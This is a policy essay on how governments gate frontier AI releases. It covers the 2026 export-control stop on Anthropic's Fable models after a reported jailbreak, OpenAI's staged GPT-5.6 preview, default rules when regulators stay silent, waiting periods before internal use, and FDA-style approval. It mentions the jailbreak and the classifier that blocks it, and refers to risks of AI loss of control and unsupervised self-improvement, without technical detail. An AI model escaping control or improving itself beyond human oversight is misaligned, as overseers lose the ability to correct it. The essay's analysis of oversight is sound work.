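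Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders could repeat the test fairly easily. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of the size of the threat. The government may have had other evidence, but it didn't publish any.

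The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce can privately inform one company that it now needs a licence to export something, and it has mostly used this power on chip sales to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, yet restricted foreigners from all countries. It also argues that answering a foreigner's question may not count as exporting the model, since the user never receives the model. Rozenshtein thinks the authority was at least plausible, but calls the letter "standardless".

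### Eighteen days of negotiation

By 14 June Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington, but the talks reached an impasse within two days. According to press reports, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts believe no AI company knows how to build such safeguards. If they and the reports were right, the government had set a condition that no model on the market could meet.

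On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which makes sense because the government knew who would use it. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable again the next day.

Fable returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If they thought this of the old safeguards too, it is hard to see why the model had to stay off for so long.

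*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, examines Lutnick's letter lifting the controls. It lists three commitments that Anthropic had made: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter doesn't define what would count as a change in circumstances or a broken commitment, and it provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

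After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find it.

Amazon's jailbreak would presumably score low on the first, because older models could do the same things. With an agreed scale, officials and the company could have argued about the jailbreak's score on 12 June. They might still have disagreed, but they would have known which test could resolve the disagreement.

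### GPT-5.6, one customer at a time

OpenAI was about to launch its own new model while Fable was offline. On 24 June Altman told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that the request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, which were concerned about how the model could be misused.

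The preview began on 26 June. Bloomberg counted 20 partners, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. OpenAI also said Sol, its strongest version, was below its own Critical threshold for hacking. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete one on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every use, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for releasing the model in phases.

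CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed this account, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release their models.

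A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*). The two statements can both be literally true, because Anthropic was under a licence requirement and OpenAI wasn't. But OpenAI had good reason to treat the government's request as more than a suggestion, because it had just seen a competitor lose its best product.

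The GPT-5.6 delay did less damage than the Fable order because it came before launch, when no customers depended on the model yet. The delay is also some evidence against the theory that the administration was simply punishing Anthropic, which it had been fighting since February over military uses of AI. However, the administration was gentler with OpenAI, which got a request and a preview rather than a 90-minute deadline like Anthropic's.

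### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework required by the June order had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish it. On 10 September CBS News found that the administration still hadn't published it.

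Outsiders know about the framework only through people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During a 30-day government review, the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access, and log everyone who used it. Several officials would carry out the review instead of a single agency.

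The limit on employees' access is a useful addition because it covers some internal use as well as public release. But officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so a company's engineers could use a model for months before the review began.

The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is defensible because the most capable models in 2026 were closed. But nobody can recall an open model after its release, so checking it beforehand matters more than checking an equally capable closed model.

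Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that attackers could use a detailed hacking benchmark to evaluate and improve their own systems. It adds that keeping the whole process confidential makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials apply the rules consistently. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who makes the decision, how long it can take and how a developer can dispute it. In Forlini's article, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, complained of "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

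### The September Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised stronger internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. The Accord is voluntary, though Duball's headline quotes a description of its commitments as "morally binding" (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

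The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed that by 31 December each company would form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further dates in January for control standards and board reviews. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

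The auditors will therefore be in place before the standards for companies' controls are due. This gap matters little if the auditors spend January learning how the company works. A bigger limitation is that each company hires its own auditor, and the announced deadlines don't require an audit before any release. A company embarrassed by a bad report might still choose to delay a model.

### Six questions for the government's gates

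The table applies the six questions from the start of this reference to the three arrangements that dealt with particular models. The table leaves out the Accord because no model has to pass through it.

| Question | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the government releasing? | Use by foreign nationals, which in practice meant use by anyone | Access for each preview customer, then in effect the public launch | Nothing formally; it reviews closed models |
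| What evidence counted? | A report by Amazon, then tests of new safeguards | Tests by CAISI | A classified hacking test |
| Who decided? | The Commerce Department, with the Treasury and security agencies involved | Formally OpenAI; in practice several government offices too | The NSA decides which models are covered; several officials review them |
| What if nobody decided? | The models stayed off | Officially OpenAI could launch anyway | The developer can release the model |
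| Who could grant exceptions? | The commerce secretary, who did so for Mythos 5 on 26 June | The offices approving customers | Not public |
| Could anyone undo the step? | Yes, within hours | Yes, though users could keep what the model had already produced | Yes, for closed models |

The Fable letter worked as a hold point because the models stayed off for as long as the Commerce Department did not respond. The GPT-5.6 preview resembled a series of small hold points, one for each customer, except that the government denied it was granting permission. That denial matters because nobody can appeal a refusal that the government does not acknowledge.

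Both cases lacked four things that other industries' gates usually have, including a public criterion. An anonymous administration official told Axios afterwards that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government, but developers cannot rely on such a remark as a standard to design for.

According to Anthropic, the letter of 12 June gave no specific details of the national security concern behind the Fable stop. When the FDA puts a drug trial on hold, it must have one of the grounds listed in its regulations and give the company a written explanation within 30 days. The Fable stop lasted 18 days, so the FDA's deadline might not have produced an explanation any sooner. A list of grounds like the FDA's would have made more difference, because Anthropic would have known what it had to disprove.

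The government also had no deadline for its answer, whereas the FDA has one once a drug company has responded to a hold. Commerce did not have to consider Anthropic's new classifier by any set date, and OpenAI's preview had no published end date. The 30-day limit in the June order applies only to how long the government can examine a model beforehand.

Finally, neither company had a set route for an appeal, so Anthropic had to negotiate. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. Waymo has a right to a hearing on its freeway ban in California. Such a right doesn't weaken an emergency stop. Officials could have switched off Fable just as quickly on 12 June and still been required to give Anthropic a hearing by early July.

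### Whether an informal gate is worse than a licence

The Cato Institute, a US think tank that favours small government, opposes an "FDA for AI", but its paper *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the informal system the White House built instead may be worse. A licensing agency set up by Congress has to give reasons tied to specific risks, hear objections and answer to lawmakers. Under the informal system, a company learns the standard only in private talks, after the government has acted. An administration with no fixed criteria can also go easy on its friends and punish its critics, and outsiders would struggle to prove it.

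Londoño also concludes that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic had given the government access before the launch. It suggests instead that going through the voluntary process did not protect the company. If cooperation doesn't make a sudden stop less likely, developers have less reason to cooperate.

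One defence of the government is that it had no better tool. Congress had not created a licensing agency, and officials had just heard from a credible company that a widely available model could help with cyberattacks. Waiting for a proper process would have meant doing nothing for months. Some people in the industry also approved of part of the result. Mike Britton, chief information officer of security company Abnormal AI, told ITPro that giving Mythos only to vetted organisations was "the right model".

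To gauge the strength of this reply, suppose, using invented numbers, that each day without Fable costs its users $50 million and that a jailbreak that releases a cyber weapon causes $5 billion of damage a day. Stopping the model for a day is worth it if there is more than a 1% chance that the jailbreak is that serious. On the afternoon of 12 June, officials could reasonably have put the chance above 1%.

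But that calculation changes if testing shows that older models handle the jailbreak's requests equally well, because an attacker could use one of them instead. The test might take a few days, and each day of keeping Fable off after that would cost $50 million and prevent almost no damage. An improvised stop can therefore become a mistake within two weeks even if officials were right to impose it, so it needs a date on which someone has to justify continuing it.

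On the night it withdrew Fable, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set by statute. OpenAI wanted a repeatable process for future models, and Congress was considering bills to create one. Improvising was easier to excuse in June, when officials had a day to respond to a report they hadn't expected, than by August, after they had spent two months writing a procedure and chosen not to publish it.

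## Halting or proceeding when nobody decides

In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed unavailable for as long as the Commerce Department said nothing. That month's executive order set the opposite default, allowing a developer to release a model if the government said nothing. Gatekeepers are silent for ordinary reasons, such as a backlog, an unfilled post or a disagreement between two offices, so the default often determines whether a product is released.

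### Four rules for silence

When nobody decides, one of four default rules can apply: work proceeds at once, proceeds after a wait, stays halted until permission starts, or halts when permission runs out. The earlier cases fall under these rules as follows.

| Rule | If the gatekeeper does nothing | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden until approved | The step never happens | Selling a new drug in the US; loading fuel at Vogtle; certifying an airliner; deploying driverless cars in California; Fable 5 after 12 June |
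| Allowed after a set time unless stopped | The step goes ahead when the time is up | First drug trials in people (30 days); drug sales under the 1938 law (60 days); power increases at Vermont Yankee (96 hours); witness points in construction |
| Allowed until stopped | The activity continues | Airliners in service; drugs with accelerated approval; software that has passed its canary; AI models under the June order |
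| Allowed until an expiry date unless renewed | The permission ends | EU conditional drug approvals (one year); the Hunterston B restart (about six months); each O-ring waiver (one flight) |

The rule often changes during a product's life, as it did for the 737 MAX once the FAA had certified it.

If an approval has an expiry date, the company must justify it again at a known time, which gives the company a reason to gather evidence early. Renewal can become a formality, though, as it did with the Space Shuttle's O-ring waivers.

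The effect of a timed rule depends partly on who controls the clock. Frances Kelsey repeatedly restarted the clock on thalidomide's automatic approval, which in effect banned the drug.

### What a silent month costs

Suppose a company asks to release a model and the official in charge doesn't answer for *T* days. Let *p* be the chance that the release would cause a loss *L*, and let *c* be the cost of each day's halt, including lost sales and work that customers couldn't do. If the model is harmless, which has probability 1 − *p*, a halt wastes *cT*. If it is dangerous, a halt avoids *L*. On average, halting is cheaper when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*cT*, which is the same as

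*p*/(1 − *p*) > *cT*/*L*.

If a halt costs $10 million a day for 30 days and the possible loss is $50 billion, the break-even probability *p* that the model is unsafe is about 0.6%. An official who is 99% sure that the model is safe should still prefer the halt.

That result assumes somebody will find the fault during the halt. If the chance of finding it is *d*, halting saves only *dpL* on average, and the right-hand side becomes *cT*/(*dL*). The table shows the break-even *p* for the same daily cost and the same loss.

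| Length of halt | Review always finds the fault | Finds it half the time | Finds it one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.6% | 1.2% | 5.7% |
| 90 days | 1.8% | 3.5% | 15% |
| 365 days | 6.8% | 13% | 42% |

This weakens the case for halting by default, because a gatekeeper who hasn't responded may not be examining the model. If so, a month's halt costs $300 million and prevents almost no harm, unless the developer or someone else is still testing the model.

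Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reaches a related result with an economic model. A lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. The starting risks are assumptions, not forecasts. Of the rules Gan tested that also slowed capability research, the best lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. In this model, most of the benefit therefore comes from the safety research and very little from the delay.

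### Irreversible harm, unknown odds and costly delay

The size of *L* depends partly on how quickly someone can undo the release. Suppose a faulty model does $500 million of damage a day. If the company runs it on its own servers and withdraws it within two days, *L* is $1 billion and the break-even *p* for a 30-day halt rises to 23%. If other people have downloaded the weights and the damage continues for 100 days, *L* is $50 billion and the break-even *p* is back at 0.6%. "Allowed until stopped" can therefore be sensible for a hosted model but reckless for an open one with the same abilities.

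A company that holds a model back can still release it next month. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping such a choice open has a value of its own when better information may arrive. Most of that value disappears if nobody is collecting information.

Human extinction has no sensible dollar figure. As *L* grows, the break-even *p* falls towards zero, and applying the formula eventually means stopping everything. People who take that risk seriously still have to argue about how likely it is and whether a halt would prevent it.

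Often nobody knows *p*. Suppose nine experts see no chance of the $50 billion loss and a tenth puts it at 10%. An official with no reason to trust one expert more than another would use the average, 1%. That is above the break-even for a fully effective 30-day halt, so one worried expert can stop a release that the other nine support.

The official will also look wrong most of the time. If 100 models each carry a 1% risk of causing a $50 billion loss, halting all of them for 30 days avoids about one such loss but delays about 99 harmless models, at a cost of $29.7 billion. The policy saves more than it costs, but the companies behind the harmless models will complain, and nobody will know which model would have caused the loss.

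Delay can also kill people. Suppose a new model would help hospitals catch infections and save five lives a day, but might instead have a fault that kills 10,000. If the model is sound, 150 people die because of a 30-day halt, so the break-even probability of a fault, *p*, is about 1.5%. Halting may still be right, but it is not obviously the cautious choice. Delaying security repairs also leaves customers exposed, which is part of the Netflix engineers' case against freezes.

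### Defaults in AI laws and bills

The European Union's AI Act contains all four rules. A developer can put a general-purpose model on the market without approval and keep it there unless the European Commission restricts or recalls it, which the Commission has had the power to do since August 2026. The makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

Other parts of the Act work differently. Some biometric systems need a certificate from an outside body before sale, which expires after at most four or five years unless the body renews it. A company that wants to test certain high-risk systems on the public, such as software that sorts job applicants, must send its plan to a national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law doesn't recognise silent approval. The US rule for first drug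 trials is similar, but an ethics committee must also approve the trial.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and a company can release a model once it has published the required documents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting companies to manage their risks while the government checks their claims. It argues that regulators who act too early may lock in bad rules and those who wait may leave people exposed, so they should start by gathering evidence. That is reasonable, but if the state finds something alarming in a company's documents, SB 53 lets it threaten the company with a fine but not hold the model back.

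A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the government does nothing or fails to persuade the judge, the release goes ahead. Officials might be able to show that the risk was imminent if a model was helping hackers attack a power grid, but hardly if it was gradually making a company's research harder to supervise. The engineers at Thiokol faced a similar burden of proof when they had to show that cold O-rings would fail.

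Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had asked for more. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for compulsory outside testing of large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. Amodei compares this to the FAA's regulation of aircraft, but an airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA certifies it. The essay doesn't say whether a model would also have to wait for the government's decision before release. If it didn't, the power to block would be weaker than the FAA's.

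His November proposal would extend the power to training and internal use, with a defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring these risks is so poor.

Two proposals do halt by default. *Certified Safe* (2024) would require a regulator's approval twice, once before a very large training run and again before deployment. It lists five difficulties:

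- companies that deploy without permission
- deciding what a model must show to be ready
- running experiments that give reliable answers
- exempting safe models early
- keeping the paperwork down.

The gate before training is the main attraction, because it comes before the company has a finished model that it wants to use.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes three licences: one for developers training a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, one for large data centres, and one for companies building products on a licensed model. An application that is substantially similar to an existing licence, with no significant gain in capability, would get automatic approval.

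Automatic approval frees reviewers for harder cases, and most updates probably don't deserve a full review. The risk depends on who judges whether an update is similar to one already approved. If the regulator has to agree first, this is a quick approval. If the company's own description is enough, the company can proceed by default whenever it describes a new feature as an existing one, as Boeing's staff planned to do with MCAS.

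### Waiting before a company uses its own model

Most of these rules take effect when a model reaches customers, so they miss the risks of internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) calls for evaluations earlier in development. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use.

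A waiting period addresses this by barring a developer from using a new model for certain purposes for a fixed time. Unlike the FDA's 30 days, it can work without a gatekeeper, because the delay happens even if nobody reviews anything.

Anthropic has promised a 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". During the wait, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, according to the commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The commitment doesn't rule out other internal uses, including safety research. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and decides for itself which models advance the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time.

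For the whole industry, Amodei proposes a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without people intervening in the process or understanding it. Companies have used AI for small parts of this work for years, so a ban on all of it would be hard to define. A wait is easier to define because it limits when a company may use a model and doesn't require regulators to divide research into permitted and forbidden kinds.

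Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how an outsider could check such a rule.

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model as it stands.
2. It sends an auditor the checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. If anyone alters the weights, the fingerprint will almost certainly change, so the developer can't pass off a newer model as the one it filed.
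3. The legal wait starts on the day of filing. It would be 10 days at first and might rise to 90, because some faults of more capable models take longer to appear.
4. Until the wait ends, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. They may also keep training it.

If a developer files a checkpoint every week and the wait is 10 days, the newest one its engineers can use is between 10 and 17 days old. Wang considered blocking further training as well, but thought developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing. Unused research ideas would also pile up, much as code changes do during a software freeze.

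Wang's rule covers a family of models once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. This baseline closes a loophole that ControlAI's automatic approval may leave open. Suppose each checkpoint scores 5% higher than the one before, and only a gain of 20% counts as substantial. A developer that compares each checkpoint with its predecessor will never have to wait. Compared with the last model that waited, however, the fourth checkpoint scores 21.6% higher and triggers the rule.

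In an emergency, such as a harmful model that a newly trained one could counter, the auditor can make an exception and release one named checkpoint early for that incident only. A standards body must then confirm or revoke the decision by a deadline. The rule would also need to specify what happens if the standards body misses the deadline.

A fixed wait guarantees time for testing, but it doesn't guarantee that the model passes, and the time may be too short. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. That is four weeks, twice Anthropic's 14-day wait. METR had four weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and spent three of them on active testing. Evaluators who already work inside a company could start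 earlier, which would make a 14-day wait less restrictive.

### How much a wait would slow AI down

A 60-day wait sets research back by less than 60 days per model, because researchers keep working with the previous one. If a new model would let them work 20% faster, they do in 60 days with the old model what would have taken 50 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 10 days. If the new model would double their speed, the setback is 30 days. The wait delays research most when each model speeds it up a great deal, which fits Amodei's description of the wait as a "control rod".

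Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much waiting periods across a series of AI models would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. They used the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI could speed up its own development. Lifland, who works on that project, published estimates for two earlier milestones.

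| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The first two columns are Lifland's, and the figures in the lower row are for a wait of 60 to 90 days. They are medians of very wide ranges, based on the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. The last column comes from Gould and Bostock, who attribute the small effect mainly to the best model already in use being only slightly behind the new one. If that gap turns out to be large, the delay will be longer.

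The two sets of estimates broadly agree, but they use the same model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Nobody has yet observed the kind of speedup in AI research that the model assumes. Still, all the estimates are well below the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped slower development might provide.

Häggström gets a similar answer with much simpler arithmetic. If there are six more generations of Claude before the company loses control, and all progress stops during each wait, the 14-day waits add up to 84 days. He calls both assumptions optimistic and thinks the offer is hopelessly inadequate.

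Other rules might slow AI progress more. Larsen and Dean (2026), who work at the AI Futures Project and advocate this policy, estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting capability research to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an explosive speed-up in AI research by about a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates such caps as about as good as waits or slightly better. It describes combining the two as ideal, since a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more effect in the long run.

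### Objections to halting by default

The practical objection is that there may not be enough reviewers. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people are qualified to staff a strong system of outside audits, such as one proposed in Massachusetts, and that training more could take longer than many people realise. Suppose reviewers can handle four models a month and companies submit five. After a year, 12 models are waiting, and a new arrival waits three months. If models are forbidden until approved, companies lose those three months for reasons unrelated to safety, but if models are automatically allowed after 30 days, many are released unreviewed.

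Lawmakers often respond to delay by setting a deadline, but US agencies missed more than half of the deadlines Congress set them between 1995 and 2014. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, describes how reformers have tried to enforce deadlines through court orders and "hammer" provisions, which impose a consequence if the agency is late. That consequence could be automatic approval, which would end the queue but reward companies for submitting applications too long for an overworked reviewer to finish.

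A deadline can affect safety even without automatic approval. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before its deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the data. Wu favours positive incentives over penalties. Drug companies already pay fees that fund FDA reviewers, who work to target dates, and ControlAI would fund its regulator similarly. If a missed deadline led to a refund and a public explanation, the agency would have a reason to hurry, but the model still could not proceed without approval.

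Companies might also relocate. Driverless truck companies developed their technology in Texas while California kept its roads closed to them. A law can limit this by covering companies that sell in its jurisdiction, wherever they are based. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers developers who put a model on the European market, even if they trained it elsewhere. But a company that uses a model only for its own research isn't selling it, so this approach doesn't work well for waiting periods. ControlAI's licence for data centres would help, since data centres are slow to build and hard to hide, but only in countries that adopt it.

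Rivals that don't wait might overtake a company that does. Häggström complains that Anthropic won't adopt the 60-to-90-day wait unless its competitors do, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any delay it can get.

This objection is stronger for longer waits. If each new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait sets the company back about seven days per model, which it can probably absorb. A 90-day wait sets it back 45 days, so two or three such waits could use up a lead of a few months. Anthropic has a fair case for wanting a law that binds every US company before it waits 90 days, but a much weaker case for limiting its wait to 14.

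A US law would leave China free to continue. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could still slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which matters more than a few months' lead in research. This argument depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips out of China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, as they would have weaker American models to copy or steal. Neither argument supports waiting indefinitely. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

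## Which features carry over to AI access and autonomy

A rule for what happens when a gatekeeper doesn't respond only helps if a gatekeeper exists and has something definite to decide. The nuclear, drug and aviation industries took decades to build institutions that meet both conditions. AI has parts of such institutions, and the missing parts are easier to supply for an agent that does one job in one company than for a frontier model that anyone can use for almost anything.

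| Feature | What it needs | How it fared elsewhere | What AI has in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent gatekeeper | Authority to refuse, knowledge of the work, nothing to gain from a yes | The NRC could keep fuel out of Vogtle; Boeing's reviewers knew about MCAS but worked for Boeing | Evaluators with knowledge but no authority; a US government with authority but no public criteria |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Something measurable, and someone other than the applicant to enforce it | Vogtle's control room had exact limits; the FDA switched criteria for aducanumab | Workable limits for narrow tasks; thresholds for frontier models that the developer can rewrite |
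| Exposure in steps | Faults that show up early, and a comparison | Canaries find common faults in minutes; 50,000 test miles reveal little about deaths | Easy to arrange for customers, but a developer's staff often use the model first |
| Controlled exceptions | A specific reason, an end date, an outside approver and a count | NASA's booster manager waived the O-ring constraint six times | Developers tend to reword or reinterpret a rule, which leaves no waiver to count |
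| Power to reverse | A working earlier state, effects that someone can undo, and prompt news of trouble | California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road in a day, but 22 days after the crash | Quick for hosted models; impossible for published weights |

The problem in the first row is the hardest to fix for frontier models, because the evaluators who know the most can't stop a release, while the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 on weak evidence. At Vogtle, the NRC had inspected the cables itself and had the legal power to keep the plant shut.

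A company that buys an agent can combine knowledge and authority more easily, because it controls the accounts the agent uses. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) separates the autonomy an organisation allows an agent from what the agent can do, and leaves accountability with the organisation that delegates. It describes five levels and expects most real applications to stay within the first three, where people still supervise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving agents standing permission for routine, easily reversed tasks, but making permissions depend on the current risk in places such as hospitals.

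### Why drug-style approval fits frontier models poorly

Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) examines whether the FDA's method, which it calls approval regulation, would work for frontier AI. Under this method, a company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to allow or veto the next step. The testing requirement and the veto support each other. The regulator usually demands more evidence than the company would want for its own decision, so the company runs more tests. The regulator can also set rules for those tests, because the company needs the results for approval.

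Staged drug testing depends on a well-defined product. A drug is a particular molecule, so its effects on one patient are evidence about its effects on the next. But a customer can retrain an AI model on new data or connect it to tools, and either change can alter the risk. A regulator might test the original thoroughly and never see the modified version. Even if the regulator did see it, it would have to decide whether the change made a new product and how much of the old evidence still applied.

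A second difficulty is that many possible harms are unfamiliar. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have standard measurements for it. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some AI harms, and there may be others nobody has imagined. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, is biased towards dangers the testers have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

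The harms can also spread across borders, so one country's strict gate gives limited protection against models from a country without one. A drug that fails its trials can be stored fairly safely, but a thief could copy an unreleased model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some training runs, as well as releases, should need approval.

Enforcement is a problem even for the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had promised 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those promises. AI developers reveal less about their products than drug companies do, and a regulator may not know that a model exists. Very large training runs are easier to detect, because they need large data centres.

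Carpenter and Ezell think that better testing methods, and experience with lighter rules such as registration and incident reports, could overcome some of the obstacles to requiring approval for AI. They don't rule approval out, but they also don't argue that AI regulation has to include it or end in it. The FDA's powers also grew in stages. In 1906 the federal government could inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but it had no veto over most new ones. Further powers came with the laws of 1938 and 1962, and that 56-year wait for a full set was harmful even with medicines. Carpenter and Ezell's own objection to this gradual route is that the worst AI risks might not leave time to learn.

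### Licensing uses instead of models

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) suggests that the FDA's approach fits particular uses of AI better than the general models they are built on. If a company sells software that finds tumours in X-rays, a regulator can check whether it finds them. A general model comes with no such specific claim to check. For general models, the institute would at least require clear documentation, and it looks to financial regulation for ways to handle system-wide risks.

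The institute, a US policy research group, also wants regulators to test whether AI products work, because nobody can weigh risks against unmeasured benefits. Most AI gates lack this requirement. Developers use frontier safety frameworks to assess whether a model is too dangerous, but seldom to assess whether its intended use is worth the danger.

The FDA has the most power over a company just before a drug reaches the market, when the company needs its approval, and much less afterwards. The need for approval also made companies find out how their drugs worked. Doctors and insurers provide a further check by refusing to prescribe a drug or pay for it, as Medicare largely did when it restricted coverage of aducanumab. AI has few equivalent checks. The institute also warns that funding FDA reviews through industry fees gives companies leverage over the agency. The same concern applies to ControlAI's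 plan for a fee-funded AI regulator.

Opponents think the FDA is the wrong model. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds to Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, who said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe". Its main example is beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA first approved one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to these drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials are blamed for approving a harmful drug but rarely for approving a good one late, so they have a reason to be too slow.

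That is a serious argument, and it applies to AI wherever a better model would save lives. The essay is less convincing on timescales. It compares the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months a model stays current, but most of those years go to research and trials. The FDA's review is meant to take about a year. Even so, a review of that length would use up most of a model's useful life.

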